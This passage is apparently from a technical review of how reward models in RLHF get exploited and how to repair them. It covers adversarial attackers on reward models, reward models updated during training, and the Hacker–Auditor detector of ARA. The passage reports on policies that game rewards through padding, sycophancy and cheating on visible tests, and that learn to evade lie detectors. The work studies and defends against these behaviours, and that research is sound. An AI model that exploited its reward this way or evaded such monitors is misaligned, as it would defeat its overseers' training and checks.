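Bukharin and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeds by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They relabelled a public preference dataset with it and trained 8-billion-parameter proxies on the new labels. The table gives the percentage of attacks on held-out prompts that succeeded. The looser test of success uses the basic definition of an exploit, and the stricter one requires a gold score far below average.

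| Attack | Looser test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100 | 100 |
| Policy trained for three times the best number of steps | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8 | 0 |
| Rewriting in another style, such as biblical prose (StyleAdv) | 0 | 0 |
| Using a response to a different prompt (RRM) | 0 | 0 |

The overtrained policy is the most important comparison because it represents what developers would find by relabelling the policy's own outputs. Its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. This supports the claim that a trained attacker finds exploits that ordinary overtraining misses.

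But the size of the gap depends on how far the policy was overtrained. The policy reached its best gold reward after 50 steps, and the comparison stopped at 150. Wolf and colleagues, whose first policy's gold reward collapsed, trained for 6,000 steps per round. Their models were much smaller, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but a longer run would probably have produced more exploits here too. The attacker also had an advantage because each of its entries was the best of four attempts, judged by how much the two reward models disagreed.

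The method's success depends more on its threshold and its weighting of the two reward models than on its filter. On the attacker's training prompts, the full method passed the stricter test 92.9 percent of the time. Without the filter it still passed 73.3 percent of the time, so filtering can't explain most of the gap to the overtrained policy. Success fell to 16.4 percent with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

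The four example responses suggest why the attacker's reward needs both unequal weights and a threshold. With equal weights, the response with scores of 4.0 and 2.0 earns as much as the response with 1.2 and −0.8, so the attacker can succeed by writing good responses. Without the threshold, the response that both models score at −3 earns $-3 + 30 = 27$, more than any of the others. The attacker then learns to write text that every reward model scores low, which is useless as an exploit.

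Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and found a different weakness in each:

- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B could give high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt.
- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could reward long texts with gibberish in the middle.
- Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave unexpectedly high scores to responses without punctuation.

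Human annotators agreed that most of these responses were worse than the ones they outscored, though the verdicts from some language models used as judges were less clear. The attacks rarely worked on reward models other than their target.

The attacker had only 8 billion parameters in each case. Finding an exploit seems to take less power than Amodei and colleagues expected, at least when a strong second reward model guides the search. They had thought an adversarial reward function would need to be more powerful than the system it checks. The second reward model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron for the first and third targets, and an unpublished model from NVIDIA, where most of the researchers worked, for the second target.

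### Constructing responses that have to be bad

A second reward model can be wrong too. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid this problem by judging a response's quality before looking at its score. Their method, REFORM, uses two policies. One learns from the original preference data and writes the kind of response annotators preferred. The other learns from the same data with every label reversed and writes the kind they rejected. The data mostly concerns harmful requests, so the reversed policy tends to give harmful answers.

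REFORM does not train an attacker. The target reward model steers one of these policies while it writes, a technique called controlled decoding. To find a bad response with a high score, the reversed policy $\pi^-$ proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of them added, and REFORM picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

$$r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

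where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ sets the importance of fluency. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and would bring the reward to 0.2, while another has a probability of 0.1 and would bring it to 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the second token wins by 0.21 to −0.07. With $\alpha$ at 1, the first wins by −0.72 to −1.40. The scores are only approximate because the reward model learned to judge finished responses, but computing the expected score of every possible ending would take far too long.

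REFORM also searches in the opposite direction, steering the ordinary policy towards low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates. The reward model fails if it scores a bad variant above the original preferred response, or a good variant below the original rejected one. REFORM adds each of these variants to the training data, paired with the original response it was misranked against and with the correct preference label.

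Pathmanathan and Huang make these variants for only 5 percent of the original pairs. They choose the pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly and most confidently, because of earlier evidence that low-loss pairs have an especially large influence on what a reward model learns. Further training on the original pairs would barely change the reward model, but the new variants have a high loss by construction.

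REFORM was tested on two public datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails from Peking University, mainly with reward models built on Mistral 7B. The search was better at finding underrated good responses than overrated bad ones. It clearly beat random changes to the text and a method that asks a language model to vary chosen attributes at finding underrated responses, but those simpler methods did about as well at finding overrated ones. Letting REFORM choose among ten or more tokens instead of five turned up more overrated responses, but they were harder to read.

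This is a weakness for preventing overoptimization, because a policy in training moves towards responses with scores that are too high, and the loop needs to find the bad ones among them. Underrated good responses matter less directly. One was a long-winded, misspelled refusal to a question about what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The reward model gave it −3.56, but gave 0.73 to an answer that suggested dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction. Retraining on this pair teaches the reward model to penalize bad spelling less, but few policies would have learned to give the harmful answer because of this error.

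The robustness tests measure the same kind of error. Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter good responses by padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. They then measured how much less often the reward model preferred the good response. Reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy on average, although they did slightly worse with capitalization. In the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35 to 45 percent. Some of the responses that REFORM had added to the training data were themselves padded, misspelled or oddly capitalized, so these tests are similar to what the reward model had just learned.

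Retraining cost little accuracy on ordinary pairs:

| Dataset | Pairs before | Pairs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each test used 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs. Accuracy may not have changed, because sampling error alone is about two percentage points. RRM, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data, was less robust on average despite using 340,296 pairs for the Anthropic data.

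The reward model kept its accuracy only when it was trained from scratch on the old and new pairs together. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell from 68.75 to 51.51 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32 percent. The attacker's pairs seem to work as a supplement to the original data but not as a replacement for it.

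*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also constructs responses with known faults. It trains a language model to describe features that a reward model favours, then tests each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If both scores move as predicted, the description counts as faithful. The researchers then select features unrelated to quality and write them into responses that people had already rejected. They leave the preferred response unchanged, so the old label should still hold. The method provides a description of each fault as well as an example, and a single description can be used to produce many training pairs.

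Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, penalize the reward model whenever its score rises after an edit that should never improve a response, such as inserting an unrelated sentence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea to reward models that judge each step of a chain of reasoning. A generator takes a correct step and tries to introduce an error that the reward model will miss.

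Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attacker that could produce only nonsense. A fixed random substitution replaced each token it wrote with another from the vocabulary. The attacker's only training signal was the score that the scrambled text received from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Before training, only 1.1 percent of the scrambled responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 did, with an average score of 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5. No sequence of random tokens beat GPT-5's answer. Exploits of this kind are therefore too rare to turn up in random text, but reinforcement learning finds them reliably, which is good evidence for training an attacker rather than testing a reward model on random samples.

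### Whether the attacker finds the right exploits

Supporters of relabelling would answer that no real policy will write scrambled tokens. Ordinary training starts from fluent text and usually includes a KL penalty, so the policy may never come near most of the exploits an attacker finds. Adding a thousand pairs about missing punctuation doesn't help if the policy always punctuates, and the reward model can overfit to those pairs if they aren't varied enough.

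The exploits a policy will reach are hard to predict, because reinforcement learning can make a rare response common. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing the reward model and the policy together. Its attacker combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that sounds legitimate, such as a forensics expert asking for a realistic deepfake to show a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. ARES then checks whether the reward model overrates the harmful answer, and whether the policy itself would answer harmfully. When a combination exposes a weakness, the attacker becomes more likely to use it in later requests.

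In an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model, the attacker produced 4,000 cases in nine hours, and 63.5 percent of its attempts exposed a weakness. Liang and colleagues consider the cases in which both models fail the most serious, because nothing in the system then stops the harmful answer. They also retrain the reward model on harmful answers that it overrates but the policy would not yet give. Relabelling the policy's outputs would miss these answers. To test directly whether including them matters, researchers could repair one reward model with them and another without them, then train a policy against each.

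A more serious problem is that Adv-RM looks for disagreement between reward models, and two models can make the same mistake. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly. Models that learn from the same data are likely to share any fault that comes from that data. If annotators preferred longer answers, both reward models will have learned to overrate length. If each gives a padded answer a score of 2 and $\lambda$ is 10, the attack reward is −18, so training steers the attacker away from padding, which Wang and colleagues call the most common exploit.

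If a reward model's annotators preferred long answers, a second reward model trained on different data helps only if its annotators did not share that preference. REFORM doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, but its reversed policy learns from the original annotators' preferences, so it would learn to write short answers. An ordinary policy would quickly find that padding raises its reward. New annotators would see the padding in their first batch of comparisons, but they would mark it down only if they did not prefer longer answers themselves.

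## The case for updating the reward model while the policy trains

Relabelling and attacker training both repair a reward model between training runs. During a run, the reward model usually stays fixed, often for thousands of steps, so an exploit that earns a high score at the first step still earns it at the last. Each step trains the policy to use the exploit more often.

Suppose the policy at first writes an overrated response once in 10,000 tries, and each training step makes it 10 percent more frequent. After 73 steps, it makes up about a tenth of the output. If developers corrected the reward model every ten steps, the response would be only 2.6 times as frequent by the first correction. People who favour this approach therefore want the reward model to change at every step or every few steps, so that no exploit is rewarded for long.

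Annotators can't work at that pace, so the labels have to come from something automatic. The designs differ mainly in what that is.

### How quickly a policy exploits a fixed reward model

*CORE* (Su, Han et al., 2026) studied the problem in Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open model that generates videos from text. The paper's reward model scores unfinished videos in the compressed form the generator uses internally. Gradients can flow directly from such a score into the generator, which speeds up exploitation. When the generator was trained against a fixed reward model alone, its videos blurred by about step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

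Adding a second training goal that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of videos with noticeable movement fell from 68 to 28 percent.

To find out why, Su and colleagues compared the reward model's internal features for real and generated videos. The two groups had separated almost completely, with only 1.3 percent of a video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated videos had gathered in a region where the reward model had no training data and gave uniformly high scores. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar drift in text and dealt with it by retraining in rounds. Su and colleagues argue that this is too slow when the generator leaves the labelled region within a few hundred updates.

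This kind of escape is slower in language models because they write discrete words, but it still happens within a single run. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems against a reward model that is given the reference answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. The reward model was good by ordinary standards, with 89.4 percent accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, and it beat a competitor with 9 billion parameters. Yet at around step 120, the policy's average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply.

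### Reference answers as labels

An early way to update the reward model without annotators was to assume that the policy's answers are worse than somebody else's. *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, or APO, proposed this in 2023 as a game between the policy $\pi$ and the reward model $r$:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{ref}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

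The second average is over reference answers. The policy is trained to raise its own scores, and the reward model is trained to widen the gap between the reference answers and the policy's outputs. The reward model trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs in which the reference answer is preferred to the policy's, and it also keeps training on the original human preference pairs. Training alternates between the two models after each epoch, so APO updates the reward model much less often than later designs do.

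In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote reference answers to about 20,000 prompts. The policies were much weaker models with 7 billion parameters, so it was mostly safe to assume that the reference answers were better than theirs. The reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs rose from 63.0 to 66.7 percent after one turn and 67.6 percent after three. Further training without the new pairs raised it only to 63.5 percent, so most of the gain came from those pairs.

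A policy trained against the original reward model beat its starting model in 69 percent of comparisons, and one trained against the updated reward model did so in 74 percent. GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and wrote the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from resembling GPT-4's style, but human evaluators also favoured APO on a sample of 100 prompts.

The assumption that the reference answer is better than the policy's gets weaker as the policy improves. When the policy writes an answer as good as the reference, APO still labels it as rejected, and the reward model can only tell the two apart by features unrelated to quality.

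### Labels from a rule-based verifier

Cooper, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, avoids this by checking answers. It updates both models in every training step:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy is trained to make responses with above-average scores more probable.
3. A rule-based verifier compares the responses with the reference answer. Cooper picks one of the correct responses at random as the preferred response.
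4. An assistant model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the verifier doesn't mark the new answer as wrong, the assistant tries again. The result is the rejected response.
5. The reward model takes a training step on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a correct one written in an unusual format. Cooper therefore uses the verifier to find correct responses and the reward model to score the policy.

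The main experiment compared Cooper against training with the same reward model kept fixed, and against training with the verifier's verdict as the only reward. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
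| Rule-based verifier | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These are plain averages of the five published scores. Hong and colleagues give 38.91 for the fixed reward model on Qwen, which doesn't match their benchmark results.

Updating the reward model beat keeping it fixed by about 29 percentage points on Qwen and 18 on Llama. But the verifier alone also avoided the collapse, and updating beat it by only 0.54 points on Qwen, the improvement Hong and colleagues report in their summary, and 0.50 on Llama. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The experiment is strong evidence against training on a fixed reward model, but weak evidence that an updated one is worth having when a verifier is available. Cooper also can't be used to test whether updating helps where no verifier exists, because it needs one to make its pairs.

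### What constructed negatives leave uncovered

Cooper's rejected responses are edited copies of correct responses, not exploits that the policy found. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose the policy learns to end every response with "This matches the official solution", and this sentence raises the score. The correct response then contains the sentence, and the edited copy probably does too. If the sentence adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels out, and the update doesn't teach the reward model to ignore it.

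The same cancellation may help explain why Cooper works. Training on two responses that differ in little except their answer makes the score depend more on the answer relative to everything else. Or the reward model may change too often for any exploit to work for long. Its accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7 percent during training, so the updates neither harmed nor much improved its judgment of ordinary responses. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could freeze the final reward model and train a new policy against it. If Cooper works only because the reward model keeps changing, the new policy should collapse like the first one.

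Cooper also has a gap on problems that the policy never solves. If the verifier accepts none of the 16 responses to a problem, Cooper has no response to edit, so it skips the reward model's update for that problem. An exploit may be the policy's only way to get a high score on such a problem. Updates from other problems may carry over, but the method doesn't ensure it.

Cooper could instead use the policy's responses that score highly but fail the verifier's check. These would include real exploits, along with correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected. Hong and colleagues' choice keeps the labels accurate but leaves out the responses that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

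### Training an opponent at the same time

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, or APRM, the attacker that inserts errors into correct steps of a maths solution keeps learning along with the reward model. The payoffs are as follows:

| Attacker's step | Reward model's verdict | Attacker's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
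| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The attacker loses a point whenever its step is still correct, so it can't succeed by making a harmless change. A program checks whether the step is wrong by comparing its meaning, nouns, numbers, and order of operations with those of a reference solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents these automatic checks as a replacement for hand-labelled mistakes.

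The reward model and the attacker both start from Llama 3.1 8B and are trained alternately, five gradient steps at a time. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps from reference solutions. The other half are wrong steps from the current attacker and earlier versions of it. Including the earlier versions keeps the reward model from forgetting old mistakes. In one problem about rolling a die, the attacker at first miscounted the odd faces. Later in training it made a subtler mistake, taking a plain average of probabilities where a weighted one was needed. The paper also proves a convergence theorem for a regularized version of the game.

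To test the reward model, the researchers had it guide four larger models, which generated up to five candidates for each step of a solution. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier method of training such a reward model, though plain averages of their published scores give about 2.3 points. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, at about 5 points, and there was none on MATH500, the benchmark most like the training data.

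In a second test, training Gemma 3 12B with APRM's reward model raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8 to 86.8 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for ReST-MCTS and 80.0 percent for rewarding only correct final answers. This is good evidence that training against an opponent that keeps changing produces a better reward model. It is weaker evidence on whether the reward model should keep changing once the real policy starts training, because APRM's opponent is an attacker and not that policy.

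*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pits the policy itself against a critic that names one specific fault the response probably has, rather than scoring it. For a biography, the critic names a claim that may be false, and for a computer program, it names an input on which the program may fail. An external validator then checks this by looking up the claim in Wikipedia or running the program. If the fault is real, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

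Write $R(x,y,c)$ for the validator's verdict, which is 1 if response $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 otherwise. A response meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so the critic's task is to find the minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The method requires little checking because, with a good enough critic, checking one requirement can replace checking all of them. For a computer program, checking them all would be impossible. The critic can also exploit the method by attributing a false claim to a biography that doesn't contain it, so the validator first checks that the claim appears in the text.

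Before training, the critic suggested testing a function for resizing drawings on an empty canvas. After training, the critic suggested enlarging a small, filled-in canvas, which revealed that the function erased the drawing.

On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supports from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. Training with a check of every claim reached 86.7 percent but needed nearly six times as many checks, and training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3 percent. The test covered 50 people, but repeated runs with a smaller model showed the same pattern. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score rose from 50.8 to 53.2 with RLAC and fell to 49.1 with a fixed reward model.

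Those comparisons change several things at once. Wu and colleagues also ran RLAC with the critic frozen, which tests updating more directly. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent as the policy learned to pass the critic's usual tests. The share stayed above 39 percent when the critic kept training. The final difference in performance was modest. The policy solved 93.3 percent of problems on the HumanEval benchmark when the critic kept training and 92.1 percent when it was frozen.

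The biography results show how a good score can hide this kind of exploitation. Qwen3-4B had a slightly higher share of supported claims when trained with the frozen critic (82.5 percent) than with the updated one (81.7 percent), but it achieved this partly by writing less. The number of correct claims per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose to 21.6 with the updated one.

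### Whether the two models settle on a shared shortcut

Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator keep adapting to each other without outside information, they can settle on shared shortcuts and stop optimizing for the intended goal. If both treat confident writing as a sign of accuracy, for example, neither is likely to correct the other. Wang and colleagues cite URPO, which combines the policy and the reward model in one model, where training only on self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge.

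APRM has a milder version of this problem. Its reward model accepted solutions that used theorems without checking whether they applied, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms didn't alternate. The researchers suspect that the attacker had trouble producing such mistakes. The reward model learns to detect only the errors the attacker can make, so training can stabilize while there are still errors that the attacker can't produce and the reward model can't detect. Consistent with this, enlarging the attacker improved results more than enlarging the reward model did.

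The usual reply is that outside labels anchor the two models. Two experiments support it:

- When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of supported claims fell to 60.7 percent, slightly below the 61.9 percent that Qwen3-4B achieved without any training.
- When the researchers behind APO removed the human preference pairs from the reward model's training, its accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. It had been 63.0 percent before the game began.

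The outside source can sometimes be similar to the policy. For programming tasks, RLAC's validator relies on reference solutions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which is also one of the models Wu and colleagues trained. They worried that the validator and the policy might share mistakes, so they repeated the experiment with solutions by GPT-4o. The average score barely changed, from 56.6 to 56.5. However, they had kept only solutions that passed existing tests, which would have removed many shared mistakes.

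CORE shows that outside labels can also be insufficient. Its reward model trains for ten steps for every step of the video generator, always on the generator's latest output. With $\hat v$ for a generated video, $v^+$ for a good real video and $v^-$ for a worse real one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(v^+)-r(\hat v)\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(v^+)-r(v^-)\big)$$

The second term compares real videos with each other, which forces the reward model to learn something about quality. If the model only compared real videos with generated ones, it could learn to detect irrelevant traces of the generator instead.

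In one version of the experiment, the generator trained to reach a fixed high score from this reward model. The share of videos with noticeable movement rose from 68 to 90 percent, then fell to 19 percent by step 750. The generator had learned to make nearly still videos, which do well on measures of consistency between frames, even though the reward model kept learning from labelled real videos.

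Su and colleagues fixed this by no longer rewarding the generator for scoring higher than a real video for the same prompt. In the full method, its reward loss is $\max(0,\, r(v^+)-r(\hat v))$, which is zero once the generated video scores as high as the real one. This was already the case on 44 percent of the generator's steps. In runs from the same checkpoint, 57 percent of videos had noticeable movement with the fixed target and 69 percent with the relative one. Another term, which pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one, added another 12 to 15 points.

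The full method raised the total score on VBench, a standard test of video generation, from 83.96 to 84.92. But its reported results stop at step 600, so they don't show whether it would still have been stable at step 750, when the other version had failed. Nie and colleagues at Meta similarly limited how far the policy could optimize in each round. In both cases, fresh labels worked best when combined with such a limit.

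Frequent updates can degrade the reward model. APO normally retrains its reward model from the same starting point at each turn. When the researchers continued from the previous turn's parameters instead, the reward model's predicted probabilities became less accurate with every turn, and the policy failed to improve in the third. A method that updates the reward model at every step has to continue from the model's current parameters. Cooper's reward model stayed stable when updated this way, but its labels were unusually clean.

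An anchor also helps only with the qualities it can check. Developers can use Wikipedia to check a biography's accuracy but not its writing, and a maths verifier checks only the final answer. For a letter of condolence, developers would have to fall back on old preference pairs or on reference answers, which label a response by who wrote it rather than by how good it is.

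## The case that retraining on exploits is not enough

The approaches described so far all try to correct the reward model's scores, but the policy still trains to raise the single number that the model returns. If the policy finds an exploit that every search missed, its reward rises as it would if its responses had improved, and nothing in the training run shows which has happened.

More retraining may not solve this, because developers can't list every exploit. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that collecting representative good responses is fairly easy, but describing every possible way to exploit a reward model is intractable. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues also implies that a reward model without exploits is an unrealistic goal. Updating the reward model during training reduces how long each exploit works, but only where labels can be produced automatically.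 Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around".

People who hold this view have proposed two remedies. One is a detector that checks every response during training and lowers the reward for any that look like exploits. The other is pessimism, which means giving a high reward only where the preference data support it.

### A game between a Hacker and an Auditor

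The detector comes from Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a method by Beigi and colleagues. ARA freezes a trained reward model and trains two more models around it. The Hacker is a language model trained to earn high rewards through exploits. The Auditor is a small network, with 25 to 50 million parameters, that estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

The Auditor takes as input the reward model's activations in the last layer before the score, rather than the response itself. The reward model condenses these 4,096 numbers into a single score. Two responses can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations may still show the difference. Beigi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, padding, and writing programs that pass visible tests by cheating. Of the programs with a reward above 0.85, 2 were genuine solutions and 303 were exploits.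 On all three tasks, the rewards of genuine responses and exploits overlapped heavily, but their activations differed clearly.

To train the Auditor, they needed examples of both. The genuine examples are preferred responses from the original preference data, checked against a separate measure for each task. The exploits have to come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. ARA therefore compares each one with the preferred and the rejected response to the same prompt. Write $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h_h$ for the activations of the preferred, rejected and Hacker responses, and $r_w$, $r_l$ and $r_h$ for their rewards. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the calculation is

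$$C = \frac{(h_w-h_l)\cdot(h_h-h_l)}{\|h_w-h_l\|\,\|h_h-h_l\|},\qquad G=\max\Big(0,\frac{r_h-r_w}{|r_w-r_l|}\Big),\qquad S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response. $C$ is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 0.70, the rejected one 0.40 and the Hacker's 0.94, which makes $G$ 0.8. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.08, and the response is probably just a better version of what annotators liked. If $C$ is 0.1, $S$ is 0.72, and the response becomes a training example of an exploit.

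Excess reward contributes most to this score's ability to separate exploits from genuine responses. Beigi and colleagues measured how often the Auditor is more confident in a random genuine response than in a random exploit (the AUC). It was 0.82 with the full score, 0.78 with $G$ alone, 0.70 with $C$ alone, and 0.74 when every Hacker response counted as an exploit.

Using $C$ also creates a blind spot. If annotators preferred a response because it was longer, an even longer one may lie in the same direction and get a low $S$. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA may miss failures that follow the preferred direction or come from faults in the preference data.

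The Hacker trains to maximize

$$r(x,y) + 0.5\,\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty, where $A$ is the Auditor's confidence that the response is genuine. A confidence of 0.9 costs the Hacker about 0.05, and a confidence of 0.05 costs it 1.5. The Hacker therefore has to find exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognize.

### Keeping the game stable

An Auditor that learns too slowly misses new exploits, but one that learns too quickly detects everything the Hacker writes, which leaves the Hacker with no signal for improving. For the first 200 steps, ARA updates the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it trains the Auditor only while the Auditor's average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is currently evading detection.

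The Auditor could also forget old exploits as the Hacker moves on to new ones. A replay buffer prevents this by storing up to 1,000 earlier responses that have a high $S$ and that the Auditor still misclassifies as genuine. When the buffer is full, ARA removes those the Auditor has learned to detect. APRM kept mistakes from earlier attackers for the same reason.

Finally, the Hacker trains against a delayed copy of the Auditor. With $\xi$ for the Auditor's parameters and $\xi^*$ for the copy's, each update is

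$$\xi^* \leftarrow 0.995\,\xi^* + 0.005\,\xi$$

If the Auditor stopped changing, the copy would need about 138 updates to close half the gap between them. This slow target keeps the two models from cycling as each adapts to the other. The stabilizers help moderately. Removing the initial 200 steps lowers the AUC from 0.82 to 0.77, and so does cutting the buffer to a quarter of its size.

### Cutting the reward of suspected exploits

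After the game, ARA freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy on the reward

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly suspicion reduces the reward. A value of 2 worked best for sycophancy and padding, and 3 for programming. Higher values reduced exploitation further but began to suppress good responses.

To test whether the Auditor provides information that the reward model's own score does not, Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with a reward above 0.85. The table gives the average scores.

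| Score | Genuine responses | Exploits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor's confidence | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With $\gamma$ set to 2, a genuine response with exactly these average values earns $0.91 \times 0.89^2$, or 0.72, and an exploit earns $0.89 \times 0.21^2$, or 0.04. The difference between them grows from 0.02, which would hardly have affected training, to 0.68. However, the formula needs positive rewards. Multiplying an exploit's reward of −2 by the same factor would raise it to −0.09, so suspicion would help the exploit.

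The gate also acts only on responses that have drifted into the region of high reward and poor alignment with the preferred direction. Late in ordinary training, these made up between 26 and 42 percent of the policy's outputs. A KL penalty constrains all outputs, including the good ones.

The test with 1,000 responses probably overstates the Auditor's accuracy. The genuine responses in the test came from the preference data, as did the genuine examples in the Auditor's training, so its score may partly reflect who wrote each response. The reported figures also come from tests of different difficulty. Beigi and colleagues give error rates of 4 to 9 percent for the gate, which imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so the average AUC of 0.82 must come from a harder set.

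Policies trained with the Auditor exploited the reward model less than policies trained on a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. This is the main evidence for calling retraining a one-time fix. But Beigi and colleagues retrained that reward model only once, so they did not test a loop of finding new exploits and retraining on them.

### Whether the policy can fool the Auditor

A frozen Auditor is also a learned model, and the gated reward is as fixed as the reward it replaces. The policy can therefore learn to produce responses that the reward model and the Auditor both overrate. Training directly reinforces this, because with $\gamma$ at 2, raising the Auditor's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 more than triples the reward.

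Beigi and colleagues answer that the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and that ordinary training puts less pressure on it. They also want a reward that doesn't shift while the policy learns. Their settings only partly support the claim about pressure. The policy's learning rate is half the Hacker's, but its KL penalty is also half as strong, which leaves it freer to move away from its starting point.

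One side experiment, which trained the Hacker on the same kind of gated reward that the policy later receives, raises more doubt. The Hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because ordinary good responses now earned high reward too. That makes the gated reward a poor objective for an attacker, but 0.44 is still a lot of exploits for a reward designed to discourage them. The Auditor was still learning, so a fully trained one may do better.

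Evidence from a related problem suggests that whether a policy learns to evade a detector depends on the training conditions. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) labelled preference data with the help of a detector that reads a model's internal activations. Some of the resulting policies became honest, and others learned to evade the detector. A more accurate detector, less exploration and a stronger KL penalty all favoured honesty. If the same holds for ARA, a frozen Auditor is safest when the policy stays close to its starting point, which is also where an ordinary reward model is most reliable.

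### Lowering rewards that the data do not support

Pessimism lowers rewards to account for uncertainty, without trying to recognize exploits. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that a response should receive less reward where the reward model is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an example with two responses to show that ordinary training ignores this uncertainty. The responses have almost the same estimated reward, and training favours the slightly higher estimate even though it is far less certain. Taking the lowest score from several reward models, as Wolf and colleagues did in some of their runs, is a simple form of pessimism.

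Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into a single reward model. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further on the objective

$$\min_r\;\max_\pi\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{ref}}[r(x,y)]\Big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

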